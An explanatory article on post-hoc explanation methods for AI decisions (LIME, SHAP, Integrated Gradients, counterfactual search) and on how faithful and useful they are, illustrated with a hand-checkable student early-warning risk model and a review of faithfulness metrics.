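# Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions: whether they are faithful to the model and whether they serve people

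## What is a post-hoc explanation, and who asks for one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's output that a separate method produces afterward, having played no part in the decision. People use one when they cannot follow how the system got from its input to its answer. A bank may use one to give reasons for refusing a loan, and a hospital may use one to mark the regions of a scan that counted most in a diagnosis. Researchers have developed many such methods since 2016 and have written a large critical literature on whether the explanations match what the system did and whether they help the people who receive them.

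The University of New South Wales (UNSW), in Sydney, has a system called the Academic Success Monitor that predicts which students will fail a course. It draws mainly on data from Moodle, the university's online learning platform, including records of individual clicks. According to Information Age's *UNSW uses AI to identify failing students*, one pilot covered about 17,000 students in 80 courses and flagged 284 of them as at risk. UNSW's *Academic Success Monitor (ASM)* reports that the model correctly identified 79% of student failures in its pilot phases. Students receive messages that suggest support services, and academics an alert.

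The system is built around a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output and that a computer has fitted to past records. Here the input is a student's record and the output is either pass or fail. Each item in the record is a *feature*, and the UNSW team chose around 40 that all courses had in common. UNSW's *Get connected with the right support during your studies* lists the five groups of features the model uses: study load, earlier students' results in the course, Moodle activity compared with classmates, marks so far and past grades. The list is the same for everyone, so a flagged student cannot learn from it which of the five groups counted against her.

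Curtin University, in Perth, used a much simpler rule. It flagged any student who used the online part of a unit 15 times or fewer in the first three weeks, according to the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success's *Promising Practices for Equity Practitioners* (2024). Nobody needs a separate explanation of that flag, because anyone can read the rule and count the visits. A *black box*, by contrast, is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two causes. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. A machine-learned model with 40 inputs can easily be too complicated to understand, and if a university buys it from a vendor, it may also be secret.

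### Four people and one flag

Suppose such a model flags a physics student in week five. She wants to know what in her record led to the flag, whether that entry is correct, and what she can still change. A *counterfactual explanation* comes closest to answering the last question, because it describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the model would have predicted a pass if she had handed in the second problem sheet.

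Her teacher has to decide whether to act, perhaps by finding her a place in a summer course. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) uses an invented early-warning system to show why he should hesitate. The system is tested on 1,000 students, of whom 50 fail the final exam. It classifies 93% of all students correctly, but only 30 of the 80 students it flags (37.5%) fail, and it misses another 20 who do. So the teacher knows that most flags are wrong, but not whether this one is. An explanation could help him if it let him compare the model's reasons with what he knows about her, for instance that she works from printed notes and rarely opens Moodle. Kieser and colleagues also want the system to report how uncertain each prediction is, which would help him judge how far to rely on a flag, but would not explain why the model raised it.

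The developer wants to find out whether the model has learned something silly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a well-known case, in which a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. An explanation of one prediction put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Accuracy figures would not have exposed the fault, because the test posts had the same quirk.

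An auditor asks whether the university treats groups of students fairly, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones the model used. Auditors have reason to be suspicious, because whoever supplies an explanation can often choose among several true ones. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The bank withholds an equally correct explanation, that she would have got the loan if she had been male and nothing else had changed.

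The student and the teacher want a *local* explanation, which covers the output for a single input. The developer and the auditor also need *global* explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole, though they often start with a local one, as with the newsgroup posts. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) lists six kinds of recipient: those who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose data trained it, and examiners such as auditors or ombudsmen. At a university, the people whose data trained the system are former students, who may never learn that their grades were used. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) reduces the list to developers, validators, operators and subjects, and warns against sorting people by job title, since a developer may act as a validator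 during an audit.

In practice, explanations have mostly gone to developers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. Where organisations had deployed explanation methods, the most common audience was machine-learning engineers, who used the output to check models before release. Nobody in the study reported deploying a global method. Organisations withheld explanations from the public because the output often clashed with what domain experts believed, some kinds took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. The sample is small and old, and most of the organisations with deployed methods belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, so it cannot be used to estimate industry-wide proportions. But it shows that a method's popularity among engineers is poor evidence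 that students or borrowers benefit from it.

All four people are asking about the model, but they could easily mistake the answer for a statement about the world. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. Likewise, low Moodle activity may have led the model to flag the student without being the cause of her trouble with physics. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this difference remains even when the model predicts well and the explanation describes it correctly, because neither establishes that the model works the way the world does.

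### Before, during or after the computation

In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) classify explanations as intrinsic, in-hoc or post-hoc, depending on the point at which they arise. An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own design, as with Curtin's rule or a small decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. An in-hoc explanation comes from the model's internals as it computes. Many in-hoc methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and they need access to the model's weights or a particular architecture. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate explainer, which typically feeds altered inputs to the finished black-box model and records the outputs.

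Researchers disagree about which methods count as post-hoc. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished only between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws other useful information out of it. He classed gradient-based maps of an image as post-hoc but added that the division was not absolute. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, also count gradients as post-hoc, because the model's makers trained it without regard to explanation. Preece and colleagues prefer to group methods that read a network's inner states with the transparent ones. The wider use of "post-hoc", which includes gradients, makes sense because the model can reach its decision without anyone computing the gradient for an explanation.

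Intrinsic readability is also a matter of degree. Lipton observed that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Pinto and Paquette (2024) note in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that even a readable model needs someone to explain how it works. For example, the coefficients of a linear formula mean little to a teacher until someone says what they stand for.

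### Why explaining afterwards caught on

Curtin's rule needs no explainer, and the usual reason for building a model that does is accuracy. Developers expect to lose some if they restrict themselves to readable models, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged. Lipton named this as an advantage. Swamy and colleagues oppose the post-hoc approach but agree that it became the favourite because it doesn't reduce accuracy or add work in training. Rudin disputes that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are a table of meaningful features, as student records are.

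Convenience matters at least as much. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for methods that treat any model as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs. A university could then replace its model every year without changing the format of the explanations on the teacher's screen. It could also explain two models in the same terms before choosing one. The explanations could use words or other units that people recognise, even where the model runs on numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The paper also concedes that law or ethics may require an exact explanation, that local explanations of a flexible model may look inconsistent with one another, and that a readable model with a few well-chosen features is sometimes just as accurate.

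Madsen and colleagues suspect that the accuracy argument explains less of the use of post-hoc methods than people assume. In their account, companies take general-purpose models off the shelf and think about explanation later, when only post-hoc methods are still available. They add that most companies lack the staff to design a readable model of their own.

### True to the model, useful to a person

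People want an explanation to be true to the model and useful to whoever receives it. The first property is called *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation accurately represents how the model behaved on the case in question. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe how an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis for reasons that played no part in it, or a developer to look for a fault in the wrong place.

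*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, regardless of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating it with faithfulness. Readers can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but to judge faithfulness they would have to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation. Language models make this problem worse because they produce fluent reasons on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that such reasons can persuade people without reflecting the computation behind the answer.

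Suppose the physics student's teacher reads that the model flagged her for poor attendance at lectures. He has noticed her empty seat, so the reason convinces him. But when UNSW ran its pilot, the project team was still working on ways to include attendance records, which academics had asked for. For a model without those records, the explanation is plausible but false. A printout of every parameter in the model and all the arithmetic behind the student's result would be completely faithful, but she couldn't use it.

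Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary. A trial in which people decide better with explanations therefore does not prove that the explanations describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it.

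Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must meet some minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible. The plausibility requirement fits the student and the teacher better than the developer. The word "Posting" is an absurd reason to call a text atheist, and the explanation was valuable to the developer because the reason was absurd. Pinto and Paquette also accept that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign of a problem with the model.

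### From expert systems to the case against explaining

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used symbolic rules and could print a trace of their reasoning, though Preece and colleagues recall that developers found the traces hard to interpret and users mostly found them unintelligible. Neural networks leave no such trace. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik were extracting decision trees from trained networks by 1996, and methods for explaining single predictions appeared in 2010. Two later methods became standard. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* in 2016, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides an output among the features by a rule from game theory. At the same 2016 workshop where Ribeiro and colleagues argued for treating models as black boxes, Lipton warned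 that explainers built to satisfy people might produce misleading but plausible reasons, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" for choices that hid racial or gender discrimination. Rudin went further in a paper that circulated from 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explained black boxes when people could build readable models. Jacovi and Goldberg replied a year later that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also need to be tested.

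## How do the main methods produce an explanation?

The main methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose an early-warning model works out a student's risk of failing from three features:

$$\text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.6\cdot\max(a,b) + 0.1\cdot c$$

Here *a* is 1 if the student got a low quiz score, *b* is 1 if she logged in only a few times, and *c* is 1 if she never posted in the course forum. Each is 0 otherwise. The expression max(*a*, *b*) is the larger of the two values, so a low quiz score adds 0.6 to the risk, few logins add 0.6, and both together add the same 0.6. The model flags every student whose risk exceeds 0.5. The physics student shows all three signs, so her risk is 0.8. A student with none of them has a risk of 0.1.

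This formula is short enough to understand without an explainer. An explainer that treats the model as a black box would have only the model's outputs for the eight possible inputs. A student with a low quiz score, few logins or both gets 0.7, or 0.8 if she also has no forum posts. A student with neither gets 0.1, or 0.2 if she has no forum posts.

Most methods turn such outputs into a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share of the output. They usually divide up the gap between this student's output and the output for a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". If the baseline is the student with no warning signs, the gap to explain is 0.7.

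### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records how far the output falls. With images, the user covers one patch at a time, which is called occlusion. For the physics student, erasing the low quiz score leaves the risk at 0.8, because her few logins still contribute the full 0.6. Erasing the few logins also leaves it at 0.8, while erasing the lack of forum posts lowers it to 0.7. The attributions are therefore 0, 0 and 0.1, so the feature with the smallest weight in the formula ranks highest.

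A teacher could easily misread this as advice to get the student to post in the forum, which would leave her at 0.7 and still flagged. The zeros are correct, but they mean only that each sign makes no difference while the other is present. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same effect with decision trees, where changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction.

The user can also start from the baseline and add one sign at a time. That gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3, almost twice the gap. Or the user can remove features in groups. Removing the quiz score and the logins together takes off 0.6 and reveals an effect that the single removals missed. But a model with 40 features, like the one at UNSW, has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and the user has no way to know in advance which ones to try.

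The user must also choose a value to replace the feature being removed. The choice is obvious for a yes-or-no flag, but a quiz mark of 35 out of 100 could be replaced with zero, the class average or a bare pass, and each would produce a different drop in the model's output.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Adding and removing features give different answers because the effect of a low quiz score depends on which other features are already present. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, addresses this by averaging. Here, the features are the players. The method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's credits.

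Three features can be added in six orders. Whichever of the low quiz score and the few logins comes first adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each of the two comes first in three orders, so each averages 0.3. The lack of forum posts adds 0.1 in every order, which brings the total to 0.7. It therefore ranks last, although it ranked first when features were removed one at a time.

The general formula groups together the orders that have the same features ahead of feature *i*:

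$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* count as present. For the quiz score, *S* can contain nothing, logins, forum posts, or both. The weights for these four sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, so the weighted sum is again 0.3.

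Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus a base value sum to the model's output. An absent feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number does not fall.

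They also asked people to divide credit in a story that works like the max term. Three men answer quiz questions and together win $1 for each correct answer the top scorer gives. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5, which Shapley's rule splits into $3, $2 and $0. The participants' divisions matched SHAP much better than they matched two rival methods. This is evidence that people find the rule fair, which is more relevant to an explanation's plausibility than to its faithfulness.

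The proof of uniqueness applies only once someone has chosen a definition of *v*(*S*), as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, which compares three. The calculation above used a single fixed baseline. Suppose the university instead compares the physics student with a classmate who also rarely logs in but has no other warning signs. The classmate's risk is 0.7, so the gap shrinks to 0.1, and the Shapley values become 0, 0 and 0.1. Forum posts move from last place to first, although the model and the student are the same as before.

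A second definition averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the training records. If half of them looked like the student with no signs and half like the classmate, the result would be 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1.

The third definition, called *conditional*, sets *v*(*S*) to the average output among students who match her on the features in *S*. This can give credit to a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, yet the conditional definition gave non-zero values to the other seven. Such a result could badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses students' postcodes.

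Many researchers still prefer the conditional version, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard. It uses only students who could exist, whereas a baseline can produce combinations that no real record contains and on which the model's output may mean little. However, nobody knows the conditional distribution, so the software has to estimate it. A fixed baseline is safer for the auditor's question because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero.

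The number of feature combinations grows from eight with three features to more than a trillion with 40, so SHAP software usually has to estimate the values from a sample or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME starts by describing the input in parts that can be on or off, such as words, patches of an image or, here, the three warning signs. It creates altered copies of the student by switching signs off at random and obtains the model's output for each. Then it weights the copies by their closeness to the original and fits a linear formula to them. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as

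$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the black box, *g* is the simple formula, *z* is an altered copy and *z′* its on-off description. The weight π is larger for closer copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on how many features *g* may use.

For the physics student, suppose each sign stays on or goes off with equal probability. LIME samples this way for images, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. All eight combinations then turn up equally often. Let the unaltered student have weight 1, and multiply the weight by *w*, a number between 0 and 1, for every sign that is off. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the default weights of LIME's version for tables of data, and these shrink in the same way, by a factor

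$$w = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

where ν is the *kernel width*, the setting that determines how large a neighbourhood counts as local. A small *w* means a narrow neighbourhood.

With these weights, each sign is off in a share *w*/(1+*w*) of the total weight, whatever the other signs are. The linear coefficient for the quiz score is the average risk with that sign on minus the average with it off. Switching the quiz score off lowers the risk by 0.6 if the few logins are also off, and otherwise does nothing. So the quiz score and the logins each get a coefficient of 0.6·*w*/(1+*w*), while forum posts get 0.1 for any value of *w*.

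| *w* | Quiz score and logins, each | Forum posts | Risk the linear formula gives the student (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Below *w* = 0.2 (a kernel width of about 0.56), forum posts rank first. If the teacher's screen had room for only one reason, it would show "low quiz score" or "few logins" at the wide setting and "no forum posts" at the narrow one.

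The last column shows that the linear formula comes closest to the student's real risk when the neighbourhood is narrow. But a narrow neighbourhood has a drawback that this example doesn't show, because with eight combinations nobody needs to sample. With 40 features LIME has to draw a random selection, and *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the coefficients differ from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a wider kernel makes the coefficients steadier but worsens the fit near the case. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients become stable if the sample is large enough, but the sample size their proof requires grows with the seventh power of the number of parts and rises steeply as the kernel narrows. Users also can't set the width by looking at the model's shape, because they don't know the shape of a black box.

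The sampling method also affects the explanation. LIME's tabular version divides each numerical feature's range into bins, four by default, and draws one at random, so a copy keeps the original bin only a quarter of the time. If the three warning signs stayed on that rarely, the quiz score and the logins would each get 0.225 at *w* = 0.2, well ahead of forum posts, whereas equal odds produced a tie. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how two students in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two with nearly equal marks on either side of a boundary can get completely different ones.

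*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that standard sampling also treats the features as unrelated. But students who rarely log in probably post less too. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many variants that sample differently, including one that uses the case's nearest neighbours. These variants give users more settings to choose from but no guidance on which neighbourhood is right.

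Garreau and von Luxburg found that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. The trouble in the student's case comes from the max term, which no straight line fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model may be too nonlinear near a case for any linear explanation to be faithful. They also warned that the on-off parts may not be able to express what the model relies on. For example, if a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of image patches will explain why.

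LIME and SHAP turn out to be closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and gives a combination with *k* of *n* features on the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For three features, the weight is 1/3 for every mixed combination and infinite for "all on" and "all off". The infinite weights force the line through the student's 0.8 and the baseline's 0.1, which gives coefficients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. LIME at *w* = 1 has the same coefficients, but its line puts the student at 0.95 and the baseline at 0.25, so its coefficients do not divide up the actual gap.

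### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Developers with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient of its output with respect to each feature. For an image, the gradients of all the pixels form a *saliency map*, in which the brightest points show where a small change would affect the output most. Gradients require features that vary by degree, so let *a*, *b* and *c* run from 0 to 1, with *a* measuring how low the quiz score was and *b* how few the logins were.

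For a student with quiz score *a* = 1, logins *b* = 0.8 and forum posts *c* = 1, the quiz score is larger than the logins value, so it alone determines the max term. The gradient is 0.6 for the quiz score, 0 for logins and 0.1 for forum posts.

Gradients fail to show an input's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1. Likewise, if a risk score stops rising once a student has missed five quizzes, the gradient for a student who has missed eight gives no weight to missed quizzes.

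Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, collects the gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t\,(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, including the slope before the output flattens. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the attributions' total within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking that the two match.

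For the student with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, *a* stays larger than *b* along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients attributes all of the 0.6 to the quiz score. Shapley values split the same 0.6 into 0.36 for the quiz score and 0.24 for the logins, because the logins would have raised the risk by 0.48 if they had been added first. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case, which uses the smaller of two numbers, and concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

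The problem is worse for the original physics student, whose *a* and *b* are both 1. Her line runs along the crease where *a* equals *b*, and the max function has no gradient there with respect to either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses this function to show that the attribution may not exist. If the crease is replaced with a smooth curve, the two features share the credit equally, and the result is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, as with Shapley values.

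Software may return a lopsided attribution without warning. A network can calculate the max term as ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the program takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, the logins get 0.6 and the quiz score gets nothing. If the developer had instead written ReLU(*b* − *a*) + *a*, which is always equal, the quiz score would get the whole 0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected two earlier methods because networks with identical outputs could receive different attributions. Integrated Gradients avoids this in theory, but only where the gradients exist. The max term has no gradient when *a* and *b* are equal, and yes-or-no flags make such ties common.

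The user also has to choose the baseline, and any feature whose value equals the baseline's gets zero credit. Image researchers often use a black picture, so no black pixel can receive credit, even if the model has recognised a blackbird. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists some proposed repairs, such as averaging over a black and a white baseline or over training images. Other repairs replace the straight line with a different path. The method still doesn't help a university whose model is a collection of decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

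### Searching for a counterfactual

Attributions suit a person who asks why the output came out as it did. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, sets counterfactual explanations apart as answers to "how-to" questions. To find the smallest change that clears the flag, the program looks for an altered record *x\** that solves

$$\min_{x^*}\ d(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \le 0.5$$

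where *d* measures how much has changed. If *d* simply counts altered features, the student's case takes a minute to work through. Changing one sign leaves her risk at 0.8 or 0.7. Changing forum posts along with either of the other two leaves it at 0.7. Changing the quiz score and the logins together brings it down to 0.2, so the explanation is that the model would not have flagged her if she had done better on the quiz and logged in more often. Forum posts, which single removal ranked first, do not appear in it.

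Larger models have too many combinations to try, so programs take shortcuts that can miss the smallest change. A greedy search, which Ribeiro and colleagues used as a comparison for LIME, keeps removing whichever feature lowers the score most until the decision flips. Here it would remove forum posts first, then one of the other two signs, which would have no effect, and then the last one. The resulting advice to the student would be to change all three.

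The counterfactual also depends on the flagging threshold, which has no effect on the attributions. If the university flagged students above 0.75 instead of 0.5, posting in the forum would be enough by itself to avoid the flag. Someone also has to decide which features may change. If the quiz is over and she cannot retake it, *a* stays at 1, her risk cannot fall below 0.7, and no counterfactual exists at the original threshold. *d* could also measure effort instead of the number of features, which might favour several easy changes over one hard one. Models with many features often have several equally small counterfactuals, and whoever runs the search decides which of them the student sees.

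### One model, several questions

All of these results are correct descriptions of the same short formula. They differ because each method answers its own question about it.

| Method | Question about the physics student | Quiz score, logins, forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | How far does her risk fall if only this sign goes? | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Shapley values, no-signs baseline | How much does this sign add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
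| LIME, *w* = 0.1 | How steep is the best linear fit close to her record? | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | How much does this sign add as all three grow together from the baseline? | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Counterfactual search | What is the least that must change to clear the flag? | Quiz score and logins together |

Two rows happen to agree, and methods can also agree more widely. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth image models, LIME's coefficients come close to Integrated Gradients summed over each image patch. But methods that agree in one case can differ after a small change, as with the student with *b* = 0.8, and researchers have found that they frequently disagree on real models.

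Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that all of them rest on assumptions. They trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path and the distribution of the altered copies, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Their point applies even before anyone tests whether an attribution is faithful. A teacher who sees "few logins: 0.3" cannot tell what the number means without knowing which method produced it and whom it compared the student with.

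## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

A faithful explanation must represent the model's behaviour accurately, but this is easier to state than to test. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed research on language-processing models in 2020 and found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers had instead devised tests for their own papers, and these tests often conflicted.

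They did reject people's judgements of an explanation as a test of faithfulness, because those judgements measure plausibility. They also rejected comparing an explanation with reasons that people wrote down in advance, because those reasons record what the model should have used. No annotator would have marked the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism, yet the newsgroup classifier relied on it.

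Measurements also show that the explanation that best matches human judgment is not always the one most faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, it compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts when the network combines the words. The attention weights matched the human markings better, scoring 0.417 out of 1 against LIME's 0.280. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

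Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it has to leave something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. A long enough search will therefore find a counterexample to any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers were spending too much effort on such searches. They wanted to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They had no formula for measuring this and left it to the field as a challenge.

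They traced the existing tests to three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives very different explanations for two nearly identical students with the same risk is then unfaithful.
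- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Under this assumption, a list with one number per feature can be faithful.

The max term in the student-risk formula breaks the last assumption, because a low quiz score and few logins do not contribute independently.

### Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the model's output responds as the explanation predicts. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight such criteria by the response each one requires.

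| Expected response if the explanation is faithful | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict how the score changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Keeping the named features preserves the score, or disturbing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

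In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the input *x*, such as the physics student's risk of 0.8, and φ is the list of attributions.

*Infidelity* comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The test subtracts a random change, *I*, from the input. The term φᵀ*I* is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the expression in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. With yes-or-no warning signs, φᵀ*I* is the sum of the attributions of the signs that the test switches off.

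The user chooses which changes to test, and this choice can determine which attributions score better. Suppose the test switches off one sign at a time, each equally often. The student's risk then falls by 0, 0 or 0.1, depending on the sign. The single-removal attributions (0, 0, 0.1) predict these falls exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) have an infidelity of 0.06. If the test instead always switches off all three signs together, the risk falls by 0.7. This equals the sum of the Shapley values, so their infidelity is 0. The single-removal attributions predict a fall of only 0.1, so theirs is 0.36.

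Yeh and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Gradients, single removal and Shapley values each achieve the lowest possible infidelity under some choice of changes to the input. They saw this as a strength, since a user who knows which changes matter can derive the best explanation from them. But a developer can also choose the changes that give a preferred method the best score.

*Faithfulness correlation* comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*:

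$$\mu_F(\phi) = \underset{S:\,|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

Here *x*∖*S* is the input with the features in *S* set to their baseline values. The test takes sets of a fixed size *n*, usually a random sample of them, and checks whether those with larger attributions produce larger falls in the model's output. A perfect result is 1.

For the student, the result depends on *n*, the number of features removed at a time. With one feature removed, the single-removal attributions have a correlation of 1 and the Shapley values have a correlation of −1. With two removed, the results swap. Removing the quiz score and the logins together lowers her risk by 0.6, and removing either other pair lowers it by 0.1. The Shapley values for these pairs sum to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the sum is largest for the pair whose removal lowers her risk most. The single-removal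 attributions sum to 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so their sum is smallest for that pair. The small example exaggerates the swing, because two of the three falls in risk are equal and the correlation here can only be 1 or −1. Correlation also ignores scale, so attributions of 30, 30 and 10 would score as well as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, although they would score very badly on infidelity.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, in the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them, apply to a *rationale*, which is a set *R* of features that an explanation picks out without giving them numbers:

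$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

The input *x*∖*R* is *x* without the features in the rationale *R*, and *x*ᴿ contains only those features. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's score falls when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the score holds up when only the rationale is kept. To apply these criteria to attributions, the user takes the *k* highest-ranked features as the rationale.

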